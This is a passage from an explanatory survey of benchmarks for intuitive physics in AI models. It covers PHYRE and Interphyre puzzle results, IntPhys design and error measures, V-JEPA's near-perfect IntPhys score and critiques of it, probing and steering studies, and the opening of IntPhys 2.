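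This is better evidence of general physical knowledge than the same-level scores, because there had been no practice on Catapult. The result also depends on rewriting the lessons. Given unaltered lessons from the wrong level, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 9% of the Two Body puzzles, slightly fewer than with no lessons, and its score on Down to Earth fell from 77% to 28%.

### Is this search or intuition?

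A model that can run the true simulator two dozen times may not need physical intuition, because it can search until something works. An agent that writes its own simulator raises a similar problem.

A rough calculation shows that the objection has force. The random agent solved no puzzles on Catapult or Pass the Parcel, but a success rate of one placement in a hundred could easily go unnoticed in a sample of that size. At that rate, 24 random placements would solve

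1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

of the puzzles, about as many as Sonnet solved on Pass the Parcel with tools alone. So Sonnet's tools-only scores may reflect very little physical insight. Astra's 92% on Catapult is much too high for blind search of this kind.

The main reply is that people also learn by trying, as they did in Virtual Tools. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that using a failed attempt to improve the next one takes a kind of reasoning, since the agent has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Sonnet's inference from "the basket barely moved" to "the angle was wrong" is this kind of reasoning, even if a written lesson prompted it.

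The reply justifies letting a model experiment, but the experiments still have to be counted. PHYRE lowers the score with every failed attempt, while Interphyre's success rate is the same whether a model solves a puzzle on the first trial or the twentieth. The average number of turns only partly makes up for this, because a turn may be a full simulation or just a look at the scene. Practice also has to be counted, because Sonnet had worked through 56 puzzles from a level before its test, whereas the people who played PHYRE saw one puzzle from each template.

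The no-tools scores come closest to measuring intuition, but many people would probably also fail if they had only one placement. Human scores on the same levels would show how much of the 0% is due to the models' weakness and how much to the difficulty of aiming.

Chandra and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to look for physical knowledge inside a model instead of inferring it from the score. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the internal activity of the small language model Qwen3-8B, how a run would end after a change such as removing an object. On three levels, the classifiers beat chance, but only when the researchers accounted for which solution each puzzle called for. The model may therefore hold some information about how a scene will unfold, even where it cannot use that information to find a placement that works.

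## IntPhys: telling possible videos from impossible ones

Scores on PHYRE and Interphyre depend partly on how well an agent aims, but tests based on judging videos avoid this complication. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018; the title gives the year of the revised version) adapts the violation-of-expectation method from infant research into a test of this kind. Any system can take the test if it can give each video a plausibility score, a single number for how likely its events are. Riochet and colleagues compare their benchmark to unit testing in software, which checks small parts one at a time and does not guarantee that the whole program works.

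### Three blocks of eighteen scenarios

IntPhys has one block of videos for each of three principles from infant research. The impossible videos show objects that appear or vanish (permanence), change shape (shape constancy) or jump from one place to another (continuity). Riochet and colleagues made the scenes with Unreal Engine, a program for building video games, and randomly varied the camera position and the objects' shapes, textures and paths.

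Each block has 18 scenarios. The impossible event happens either in plain view or behind a screen, and there are one, two or three objects. The objects stay still, move with one violation, or move with two violations that cancel out. With two violations, for example, an object may vanish and later return, so the end of the video is consistent with the beginning.

The test set has 3,600 videos per block, with 200 for each scenario. Its labels are secret, so researchers must submit their plausibility scores to a website. When Meta (2019) launched the public challenge, it allowed each participant one submission a day and at most 100 overall for each task, which made it hard to find the answers by trial and error. A smaller development set has public labels, and researchers can use it to choose between versions of a model. Riochet and colleagues report 360 videos per block in this set, but Garrido,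 Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, count 120.

The training set has 15,000 videos of about seven seconds each, roughly a day of footage, and shows only possible events. Melnik and colleagues point out that if it included impossible ones, a model might learn to recognise them by some statistical feature unrelated to physics. The test videos come with the outline of every object, but the outlines' labels change randomly from frame to frame, so a model has to work out which object is which.

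### One set of four videos

The test videos come in matched sets of four. In one permanence set, a screen rises in front of one or two still objects, hides them completely, and comes down again.

| Video | Before the screen rises | After it comes down | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One object | One object | Yes |
| B | Two objects | Two objects | Yes |
| C | One object | Two objects | No |
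| D | Two objects | One object | No |

Video C joins the first part of A to the last part of B, and D joins the first part of B to the last part of A, both at a point where the screen hides everything. Together, these two impossible videos contain exactly the same frames as the two possible ones, so no single frame shows whether a video is possible.

The set also defeats any model that judges the two parts separately. Suppose such a model scores the openings with one and two objects a₁ and a₂, scores the endings b₁ and b₂, and adds the two parts. Its totals are

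possible videos: (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂)

impossible videos: (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁)

These are equal whatever the four numbers are. A model that only rates scenes with two objects as less plausible gets no advantage from doing so. To do better, it has to relate what came after the screen to what came before.

Models can still use some shortcuts. When the impossible event happens in plain view, an object appears or disappears from one frame to the next, and a model can detect the sudden change in the image without knowing anything about objects. When a screen hides the event and the objects are still, a model can look for a difference between the beginning and end of the video. This requires memory, but no knowledge of where the objects were in between. The scenarios with two violations block this second shortcut because the beginning and end match.

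Editing can also leave traces in a video file, but Garrido and colleagues note that IntPhys stores every frame separately, which avoids compression artefacts that might show where clips were joined. They also tested 20 untrained networks on pairs of videos from the development set. The networks averaged between 51% and 52% on each principle, close to the 50% expected by chance. This rules out the crudest cues, but not cues that a network has to learn first, such as how rarely things change suddenly.

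### Relative and absolute error

Riochet and colleagues score a model in two ways. The relative error is the share of matched sets in which the two impossible videos together get a higher plausibility score than the two possible ones. The absolute error is the probability that a randomly chosen impossible video scores higher than a randomly chosen possible one, whether or not they come from the same set, with ties counting as half.

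A model can do perfectly on the relative measure and badly on the absolute one. Take one possible and one impossible video from each of two sets, with these invented scores:

| | Possible video | Impossible video |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scene | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Crowded scene | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Within each scene, the possible video scores higher, so the relative error is zero. But the impossible video of the simple scene (0.7) scores higher than the possible video of the crowded scene (0.5), so no cut-off would separate the possible videos from the impossible ones. This makes one of the four comparisons between a possible and an impossible video wrong, and the absolute error is 25%.

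More scenes make this worse. With N such pairs, each in its own range of scores, the absolute error is

(N − 1) / (2N)

which is 25% for two pairs and 49.9% for 900. A model could thus be right about every pair and still look as if it were guessing. This is an extreme case, but Riochet and colleagues saw the same effect in their own results, because some scenes are much harder to predict than others.

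The absolute measure is closer to everyday life, where there is no matched possible event for comparison. It also avoids a flaw in the relative measure, whose formula, as written, does not count ties as errors. A model that gave every video the same score would therefore have a relative error of zero but an absolute error of 50%.

### Two networks and 540 people

Riochet and colleagues built two networks to test how much intuitive physics a system could learn from watching video alone. Both take two frames and predict a later one. Predicting every pixel did not work, especially with small objects on detailed backgrounds, so the networks predict a simplified image that labels each point as background, screen or object.

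One model is an encoder-decoder, which compresses the input frames into a short numerical description and builds the predicted image from it. The further a real frame is from the prediction, the lower its plausibility score. The other model is a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The second part's output serves as the plausibility score. In both models, the least plausible frame determines the video's score.

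The researchers trained each network to predict either 5 frames ahead (a third of a second) or 35 frames ahead (a little over two seconds). They also recruited 540 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person watched eight examples of possible videos and then rated 40 test videos from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). The table gives the relative error of the encoder-decoder and of people.

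| Relative error (%) | Network, 5 frames ahead | Network, 35 frames ahead | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, visible | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Permanence, hidden | 49 | 52 | 15 |
| Shape, visible | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Shape, hidden | 49 | 52 | 17 |
| Continuity, visible | 28 | 32 | 21 |
| Continuity, hidden | 49 | 51 | 42 |

When the event was visible, the encoder-decoder did about as well as people on permanence and shape, and the adversarial network made more errors than the encoder-decoder. Both networks performed at chance when a screen hid the event.

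Sudden changes in the image probably explain much of the network's success on visible events. It made almost no errors in any block when the objects were still. In the continuity block with moving objects, the 35-frame version had an error rate of 47% with one violation and 48% with two, compared with 28% and 16% for people. When nothing else is moving, an object's jump changes the image abruptly, but a jump by an object already in motion is easier to confuse with ordinary motion.

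The absolute errors were higher. The encoder-decoder's error ranged from 33% to 46% on visible events and was 50% on hidden events in every block. People's average error on individual videos was 18% to 28% for visible events. For hidden events, it was 30% on both permanence and shape, and 47% on continuity.

People did worst when a moving object jumped to a new position while hidden behind a screen, with relative errors of 51% for one violation and 46% for two. The detailed figures in *IntPhys 2019* show this near-chance result for hidden objects, although the text attributes it to visible ones. A ball that comes out from behind a screen slightly too early or too late apparently looks normal to most people. Similarly, the four-month-olds gave no sign of noticing when an object's time behind a wide screen did not match its speed.

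People could do better than the human scores indicate. Participants rated 40 videos in about seven minutes, or roughly ten seconds per video including viewing time, for a dollar. The four videos in a set also usually went to different people, who may have used the six-point scale differently.

Riochet and colleagues suggest that people missed some hidden double violations because they only compared the number of objects at the beginning and end. The evidence for this is weak, because the average error on individual videos of hidden permanence events was 29% with one violation and 30% with two.

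### Why a short prediction misses a hidden change

In video C, one object becomes two behind the screen. The network that predicts five frames ahead takes two frames as input. Before the screen rises, both input frames show one object, and so does the frame five steps later. While the screen is up, the input frames show only the screen. When the screen starts to come down, the network has to predict what will appear, but its input frames don't show how many objects there were. Once both input frames show two objects, the network correctly predicts two.

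No step in this process connects the frames before the screen with the frames after it, so the network treats the end of video C the same as the end of video B, where two objects were there all along. Training it for longer on the same task would not help, because it never receives the information it needs.

Predicting 35 frames ahead should help, because the input frames can then come from before the screen hides the object and the predicted frame from after. Riochet and colleagues write that it did help, but the error they report for hidden events stayed between 51% and 52%. One likely reason is that a prediction made from two frames, more than two seconds ahead, is too vague to show whether an object is missing.

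Another solution is to keep a record of each object. Riochet, Sivic and colleagues (2020), in *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos*, built a model that does this in several steps:

1. An object detector finds the objects in each frame.
2. A forward model predicts where each object will be next, taking account of the other objects.
3. If the detector finds an object near the predicted place, the model updates its record. If it finds nothing there, perhaps because a screen is in the way, the model keeps the predicted position and continues from it.
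4. A second network draws what should be visible if the objects are where the record puts them, with nearer objects covering those behind.
5. The video is implausible if the objects' motion departs from the predicted motion, or if the drawing does not match the real frames.

If a ball vanishes behind a screen, the model's record still contains the ball when the screen comes down, so the drawing made from that record shows a ball where the video shows none. In the comparison by Garrido and colleagues, the model's relative error on hidden events was 19% for permanence and 31% for shape, far better than guessing. On continuity, where its error was 47%, both the model and people did little better than guessing.

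### The infant method and a network with memory

Piloto and colleagues applied the violation-of-expectation method to neural networks in 2018, the year IntPhys first appeared. They tested five concepts, three of which largely overlap with those in IntPhys. The other two were solidity, tested with a block that falls through the bottom of a container, and containment, tested with an object that stays behind when its container moves.

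Their network has an external memory, so it can use information from before an object disappeared. Before each frame, it forms a prior, a probability distribution over possible descriptions of the scene. After receiving the frame, it revises this into a posterior. The surprise score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the revision went:

surprise = sum over all descriptions z of q(z) × log( q(z) / p(z) )

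where p is the prior and q the posterior. Suppose there are only two descriptions, "the box is there" and "the box is gone". If the prior gives the box a 90% chance of being there and the posterior gives it 1%, the surprise is about 2.2 with natural logarithms. If the probability only moves from 90% to 95%, it is about 0.02. (The real network describes a scene with 256 numbers, which have no such simple meaning.) Piloto and colleagues chose this measure because earlier research had found that it predicts how long people look at something.

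The network trained on 100,000 ordinary examples of each concept and as many controls, which are possible videos that end like the impossible ones. In one control, a plank falls flat on an empty floor, so a flat plank should not be surprising in itself. This training gives the network more help than IntPhys does, because the IntPhys training videos are not designed around the test events.

In tests on 8,000 new pairs per concept, surprise was higher on average for the impossible videos in all five concepts. When one network learned all five together, this held for every concept except containment. The network can also render its predictions as images. After a cube disappeared under a falling plank, the predicted image still showed the plank resting on the cube.

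An average difference can be reliable and still very small. When Piloto and colleagues trained and tested their network on IntPhys's development set, the difference was statistically significant but only 0.15 standard deviations. If the differences between pairs followed a bell curve, the network would have been right about 56% of the time. By the same estimate, the network trained on continuity was right on only about 52% of pairs after the researchers added a third pillar to the scene. The network trained on unchanging objects did much better on scenes with more objects than its training scenes, with an estimated accuracy of 94% for changes of position, 86% for shape and 78% for colour.

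### Does surprise measure broken physics or unusual motion?

Surprise scores are evidence of intuitive physics only under an assumption stated in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025): if a model's predictions capture real-world physics, its surprise should be lower for possible videos than for impossible ones. But a video can be hard to predict for many other reasons. Garrido and colleagues found that a model's surprise jumps when an object enters the scene, even though this breaks no law of physics. They reduced this effect by computing each prediction from several different amounts of earlier video and keeping the lowest surprise score.

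Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, 2026) tested the problem directly with V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that predicts video in latent space instead of pixels. In their simulated scenes, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
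|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. This gave the right answer over the opening, where stopping in mid-air is impossible, but the wrong answer over the solid platform. Testing only the opening would have made the model appear to understand support.

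Hristov and colleagues also chose a cut-off on separate scenes and counted every video above it as impossible. This method was right 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. It labelled about 69% of the possible videos impossible, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform. The model's error also depends on things other than motion. In another experiment, a smaller version of the model had a higher average error on clips that repeated a single frame than on the original moving clips.

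These results are a serious problem for using surprise to judge videos one at a time, as IntPhys's absolute measure does, but less of a problem for the relative measure. The four videos in the table form a balanced set like those in IntPhys, with one stopping ball and one falling ball on each of the possible and impossible sides. If stopping always increased the error by the same amount, it would raise both totals equally and not affect their comparison. In balanced pairs, such a bias would give one right answer for every wrong one. It could hide what a model has learned, but it could not by itself produce a high score like the 98% that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, later reached on IntPhys pairs.

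Balancing does not help when the unusual motion occurs only in the impossible videos, as with IntPhys's visible jumps. A model that detects only sudden changes would then give the same answers as one that detects violations of physics, so results on hidden events are better evidence of physical understanding.

A model may also reach the right total for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared the surprise over the whole image with the surprise at the place and time of the violation. They trained a small V-JEPA model on footage from cameras worn by young children and tested an early version of it on 150 pairs from a later dataset by Piloto's group. The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs. In 19 of these, only the whole-image measure was right, so the correct answer came from somewhere other than the violation. The model got fewer than half of the pairs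 right on either measure, and such disagreements may be rarer in a model that solves nearly every pair.

Xu and Cai found a related problem in an IntPhys pair. Where the two videos differed, three of the four models they compared had a higher error for the possible video. They suggest, but did not test, that this happened because the possible video contained a moving object that was absent from the impossible one. A moving object is harder to predict than empty floor, so a model's error can be lower when the object has impossibly vanished.

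## V-JEPA: near-perfect on IntPhys after watching ordinary video

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), a general video model, chose correctly in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It had trained only on ordinary footage, most of it online tutorials on subjects such as cooking. Earlier models that coped with hidden events had help that V-JEPA lacked. One kept an explicit record of each object, and another trained on scenes built around the test events. Researchers still dispute whether V-JEPA's score reflects an understanding of physics.

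### Filling in the hidden parts of a video

V-JEPA trains on clips of 16 frames, which cover about three seconds. It divides each clip into patches that are 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long. Training then works as follows:

1. A program masks large blocks of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into a latent description, which is a list of numbers for each patch.
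3. A predictor uses these lists to predict the descriptions of the masked patches.
4. A second encoder receives the complete clip and computes the descriptions that the predictor should have produced.
5. The training procedure adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the difference smaller. The second encoder's parameters slowly follow those of the first.

A model that predicts pixels has to reproduce every detail, including unpredictable ones such as the exact flutter of leaves in the wind. V-JEPA's encoder can leave such details out of its descriptions, because keeping them would make the predictor's task harder. It could also give every patch the same description, which would be easy to predict but useless. The slowly changing second encoder helps prevent this.

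Nothing in this task refers to objects or physical laws. Each block stays masked from the first frame to the last, and V-JEPA can use the rest of the picture in every frame, so it is not even trained to predict the future.

### From prediction error to a choice between two videos

To test the model, Garrido and colleagues give it the first C frames of a short window and have it predict the description of the next M frames. The surprise score for a window that starts at frame t is

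S(t) = ‖ predicted description of the next M frames − actual description of those frames ‖

The double bars stand for the size of the difference, which comes from comparing the two descriptions number by number.

The window then moves two frames forward, and the model makes a new prediction. On IntPhys, the researchers keep every second frame, which leaves 50 frames of a 100-frame video. With windows of 16 frames, this gives 17 scores:

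average surprise = ( S(1) + S(3) + S(5) + … + S(33) ) / 17

The researchers do this for both videos in a pair and count the one with the higher average as the model's choice of impossible video.

Each window covers about two seconds. If a screen hides an object for less time than that, some windows begin while the object is in view and end after the screen has come down. The prediction can then conflict with what appears, even though the impossible change happened out of sight. In a longer example from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a ball was hidden for almost 200 frames, and V-JEPA's surprise score was no higher when the ball failed to reappear.

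### Results on IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel

Garrido and colleagues also used two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel. GRASP consists of simulated scenes with little variety. According to *Time-JEPA* (2026), it has 2,048 matched pairs of videos from 16 families of scenes, covering eight physical properties. InfLevel uses real footage of objects and containers, filmed so carefully that the two videos in a pair otherwise differ only in lighting.

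The largest V-JEPA model scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, without training on any of these videos or on the task of spotting impossible events. Untrained networks scored close to chance on IntPhys but sometimes did better on GRASP, averaging 58% on one property, so the GRASP videos contain cues unrelated to physics. On GRASP, it is therefore fairer to compare V-JEPA with untrained networks than with the 50% expected from guessing.

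The researchers also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts the pixels in masked parts of a video, and two vision-language models, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked the vision-language models which of two videos broke the laws of physics. All three scored only slightly above the untrained networks.

These comparisons have weaknesses. VideoMAEv2 was trained on different videos from V-JEPA, so its lower score may not be due to predicting pixels. Gemini did not pick a video in 10–15% of cases, for example answering that both were plausible, and the researchers counted these as errors. Random guessing on the remaining cases would give an overall score of about 43–45%. Both vision-language models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

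### Principles on which V-JEPA failed

For a closer look, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA model five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. On IntPhys, it averaged 84–86% on each of the three principles. The other tests gave a more uneven picture:

| Pairs judged correctly (%) | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP: an object pushed off a platform falls | 98.1 | 58.4 |
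| GRASP: a dropped object falls | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP: permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP: continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP: an object does not change its motion for no reason | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel: permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

V-JEPA did not reliably beat the untrained networks on GRASP's tests of colour, solidity and collision. In the collision test, the impossible video shows an object staying still when another hits it. Most PHYRE solutions depend on collisions, so a high score on IntPhys is not evidence that a model could predict what happens in a PHYRE puzzle.

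Garrido and colleagues suggest several reasons for these failures. The model receives only a few frames per second, and collisions are brief. Interactions between objects may also be rare in the training videos.

V-JEPA also failed InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity, but these were nearly impossible for it. Some of the cups, for example, have no bottom, and only an introductory clip shows this. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, so it no longer has that clip when the main event happens. When the researchers relabelled the videos as if all the containers were normal, the scores of both V-JEPA and the untrained networks rose, so part of V-JEPA's gain probably came from cues unrelated to physics.

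The scores on GRASP and InfLevel are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the number of context frames that worked best for each principle. With two context frames for every principle, V-JEPA did slightly worse but still beat the untrained networks.

GRASP remains hard for models of this type. *Time-JEPA* reports that a model trained on both video and measurements of physical processes over time scored 57.8%, 2.2 points more than a similar model trained on video alone.

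### What the model needed to learn from

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA with different videos, sizes and masks to find out what its IntPhys score depended on.

The type of training video strongly affected the results. Training on tutorials alone gave the best scores, and clips of activities such as playing basketball gave scores above chance. Short clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, left the model almost at chance, although they seem well suited to teaching physics. The tutorial collection is much larger, at about 15 years of video, but size can't fully explain the difference, because a random sample of just 128 hours of tutorials was enough to score above 70% on every principle. The roughly 200,000 action clips, at a few seconds each, probably add up to more than 128 hours.

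The model trained on 128 hours of video went through the same footage about 2,000 times, because the researchers fixed total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video. The result is therefore less comparable to how little experience an infant needs than it may sound.

When the researchers shrank the collection, keeping a short piece of every tutorial worked less well than keeping fewer tutorials whole. This suggests that long stretches of motion in one place are more useful than many different places.

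A small model with 115 million parameters still scored above 85%. Larger models generally did better in these experiments, but *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) found a less regular pattern with V-JEPA 2. From smallest to largest, the three model sizes scored 76.6%, 96.9% and 88.5% on IntPhys, and 56.1%, 53.0% and 65.1% on GRASP. The middle size did best on IntPhys but worst on GRASP, which would be surprising if both tests measured the same general understanding of physics.

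The choice of mask had little effect on the IntPhys score. Masking 90% of the patches at random, instead of masking large blocks, lowered it by about 5 points, compared with a drop of about 20 points on action recognition. Masking the last quarter of every clip as well, which gives the model practice in predicting the future, slightly lowered the IntPhys score.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics from a general learning method, without built-in knowledge of objects. Their experiments support this for the events in IntPhys, but they can't show what infants are born with, since a machine may learn the same thing in a different way.

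### A small difference that is almost always there

V-JEPA did even better on IntPhys's private test set. The largest model was wrong on at most 0.3% of pairs for any principle, while people were wrong on 12.5% to 30%. It made almost no errors even on hidden jumps, which most people do not notice.

But the difference in surprise behind these choices is tiny. On the development set's permanence videos, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Within a pair, the impossible video scored higher by 0.008 on average, or about 1.4%. Scores typically varied by 0.012 to 0.016 between scenes, so the scene affected the score more than the violation did.

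IntPhys's matched pairs cancel out the effect of the scene, but *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* warns that average surprise is very sensitive to noise because the surprise curves for possible and impossible videos are so similar.

To judge videos one at a time, Garrido and colleagues used each video's highest surprise, because it worked better overall than its average surprise.

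| Error on single videos (%) | V-JEPA, visible event | People, visible event | V-JEPA, hidden event | People, hidden event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 8.0 | 18 | 28.1 | 30 |
| Shape constancy | 11.9 | 22 | 29.7 | 30 |
| Continuity | 7.8 | 28 | 43.9 | 47 |

V-JEPA still did at least as well as people, but its advantage was large only when the event was visible and a sudden change in the image could reveal it. A smaller V-JEPA model had an error of 48–49% on hidden events, close to guessing, so size mattered much more here than it did with pairs.

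### Videos flipped and played backwards

Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) raise a different challenge in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a poster presented at the Vision Sciences Society's May meeting. They argue that V-JEPA may be reacting to unusual motion, such as the sudden jump of a teleporting object, rather than to broken physics.

To separate the two explanations, they transformed the videos in GRASP and IntPhys in ways that preserve these basic patterns of motion but may break the physics:

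| Change to the video | Effect on the physics | Surprise on GRASP | Surprise on IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right swapped | None | No | Yes |
| Turned upside down | Breaks gravity | Yes | No |
| Played backwards | Can break gravity or momentum | Yes | No |

Swapping left and right is the control. A ball can roll off a table to the left as easily as to the right, so a model that responds only to physics should show no extra surprise. Turning the video upside down makes the ball fall upwards. Playing it backwards turns a ball that slows to a halt into one that starts to roll by itself.

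On GRASP, V-JEPA behaved as a model with some understanding of gravity and momentum should, but on IntPhys it did the opposite. Its surprise at left-right swaps is particularly odd because its training included randomly mirrored clips, so both directions should have been equally familiar.

The lack of surprise at reversed IntPhys videos is easier to explain. In some of them, a screen rises and falls in front of objects that never move, which looks just as possible backwards. That doesn't explain the result for upside-down videos. The GRASP result could also have another explanation, since an upside-down scene has its floor at the top and might look unfamiliar even if nothing moved.

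Hu and colleagues give no figures in their summary, and their work is continuing, so the size of these effects is unclear. The 98% score still stands, since it comes from pairs that differ only in the violation. But the results weaken the claim that V-JEPA's surprise measures broken physics, because surprise rose after a change that left the physics intact and did not rise after one that broke it. Hristov and colleagues similarly found that V-JEPA 2's prediction error fell when they shifted the colours of a whole clip, although the objects moved exactly as before.

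Unusual motion also doesn't fully explain V-JEPA's success. When an IntPhys event is hidden behind the screen, no object visibly jumps, so to get nearly all these pairs right the model has to connect what was there before the screen rose with what is there afterwards. This ability is part of object permanence, though it falls short of a general understanding of physics.

### A high score without any training on video

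Another 2026 study, *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues), shows how far a model can get without learning to predict motion. It used four image networks trained only on still pictures. Each network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space that moves as the video plays.

In a possible video, the point tends to move smoothly. An impossible event tends to make it change speed or turn sharply. If v is the point's movement from one frame to the next and w is its next movement, the angle between them is

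angle = arccos( v · w / (|v| |w|) )

An angle near zero means the point is moving in a nearly straight line. The researchers measured how irregular each video's path was and chose the video with the more irregular path as the impossible one. They reached 93.3% on IntPhys 2 by combining the four networks. IntPhys 2 is a harder successor to IntPhys, and V-JEPA 2 does little better than chance on it.

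Internò and colleagues do not claim that these networks represent physics, and their comparison with human brain activity gives a reason for caution. While a screen hid the objects, a brain signal linked to tracking objects stayed high, but the networks' signal fell almost to zero. Afterwards, the networks' signal rose if an extra object came out and fell if one was missing, so a rule that always picks the higher signal would be right about the extra object and wrong about the missing one.

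V-JEPA may not work the same way, but this shows that a high score at spotting impossible videos is weak evidence of understanding unless other tests back it up.

### Measuring surprise where the violation happens

In larger models, Xu and Cai also compared surprise over the whole image with surprise at the violation itself. They measured the second by counting prediction error only in the patches where the object differs between the possible and impossible videos.

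The results depend on the model. One large V-JEPA model was the same size as the one that scored 98% on IntPhys and was trained on the same video collections. Its accuracy on continuity pairs from a dataset by Piloto's group rose from about 68% to 73% when only the marked patches were counted. This supports the claim of understanding, because background differences would not produce such a result. For a smaller model trained on head-camera footage from three children, accuracy fell from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success must have come from elsewhere in the picture or from another moment.

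Wherever the researchers measured surprise, all four models in the study scored below 50% on pairs in which an object changes direction for no reason. So even the bigger models had not learned from large-scale video training to predict that an object will keep its direction, at least in these scenes.

Agreement between the two measures does not by itself show that a model understands physics. In one model, they agreed on about 89% of pairs before any training, 59% partway through and 89% at the end, when the model's accuracy was still close to chance.

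### Reading physics from the inner layers

Besides measuring surprise, researchers can find out what a model has learned by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact from the numbers inside the model. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each layer of V-JEPA 2 to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Probes on the early layers performed close to chance. Accuracy rose sharply to around 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. Probes could decode a ball's speed from the earliest layers onward, but they could decode its direction only from about the depth where they could separate possible from impossible videos.

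The researchers then disabled part of the network's attention, but only in the layers where the sharp rise occurs. Attention lets the description of one patch draw on others.

| Attention removed | Direction of motion (1 is perfect) | Possible or impossible (%) | Recognising photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| To patches close in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| To patches close in both space and time | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

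Judging the videos therefore requires comparing moments in time, unlike judging a still photograph. This supports the view that the network computes something about how a scene changes and does not respond only to how the scene looks.

It is less certain that the layers represent physics. Probes that detected out-of-order video frames improved at the same depth. The layers may therefore compute whether a video is coherent over time, which would be enough to detect many impossible events without any specific knowledge of objects.

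Joseph and colleagues also argue that V-JEPA 2 does not work like the physics engine that Battaglia and colleagues proposed for people. Such an engine stores an object's direction once and uses it for every prediction. In V-JEPA 2, the numbers that indicate direction overlap with those that separate possible from impossible videos no more than expected by chance. The second row of the table supports this, since direction is still mostly readable while the judgement of possibility is at chance.

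This is reasonable evidence against one compact store of physical facts, but the lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. An object can vanish whether it is moving left or right, so even a perfect simulator could encode whether a video is physically possible differently from how it encodes direction.

### Readable information is not always used

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared V-JEPA, VideoMAE and the video generator LTX-Video. On one test, the paper's most powerful probe labeled both videos in a pair correctly for 95.0% of pairs with V-JEPA, 91.9% with VideoMAE and 83.0% with LTX-Video. Guessing would get both right for 25% of pairs.

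About 97% of these pairs came from InfLevel and GRASP, on which V-JEPA's surprise score had reached only 62% and 66%. The scores alone do not show whether V-JEPA's descriptions contain much more about these events than its prediction errors reveal, or whether the probe learned the tests themselves by training on thousands of labelled pairs from the same families of scenes.

On IntPhys 2, the same kind of probe did best with VideoMAE. It ranked both possible videos in a set of four above both impossible ones 73.9% of the time, against 64.7% for V-JEPA and about 17% for guessing. Larger models did not consistently do better. These results from Punzo and colleagues weaken the idea that a model can learn about physics only through latent prediction. VideoMAEv2's surprise scores may be near chance partly because pixel errors are a poor measure of what such a network has encoded.

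### Steering the layers

A stronger test is to change the numbers a model computes internally and see whether its behaviour changes. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried this with VideoMAE on IntPhys. A probe on one of the middle layers correctly classified videos as possible or impossible about 70% of the time. Pushing that layer's numbers in the direction the probe associates with impossible videos made the probe classify every video as impossible, and pushing them the opposite way made it classify every video as possible.

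This result follows from arithmetic. The probe multiplies the layer's numbers h by its weights w and adds a constant b. A push of strength α in the direction of w changes the probe's score to

w · (h + α w / |w|) + b = (w · h + b) + α |w|

The score must rise by α|w|, regardless of what the video shows or what the model has learned. Alam also found that pushing later layers had no effect and took this as evidence that the knowledge of physics lies in the earlier ones. But the probe takes its input from the middle layer, so changes to later layers could not affect its score. The experiment therefore neither supports nor weakens the claim that video models understand physics.

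Joseph and colleagues steered V-JEPA 2's record of a ball's direction instead. Pushing it along a single line left the direction more than 80 degrees from the target, while pushing it along all the relevant lines at once brought the direction within half a degree. This shows the network spreads direction over dozens of dimensions. But they too checked the result with probes. A convincing demonstration would change V-JEPA's predictions, for example so that it predicts that a hidden ball will come out on the other side of the screen.

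## IntPhys 2 and later video tests

After V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, newer models had little room to improve on it. In June 2025, Meta released a successor, *IntPhys 2*, with more realistic scenes and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Every model tested scored close to chance, while people still got almost everything right. In November 2026, other researchers reported a flaw in the original IntPhys that explains part of the drop in scores.

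### Four principles, always out of sight

IntPhys 2 contains 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long. They test permanence, continuity, immutability and a new category, solidity. Immutability means that an object keeps its shape and structure, which is close to shape constancy in the original IntPhys.

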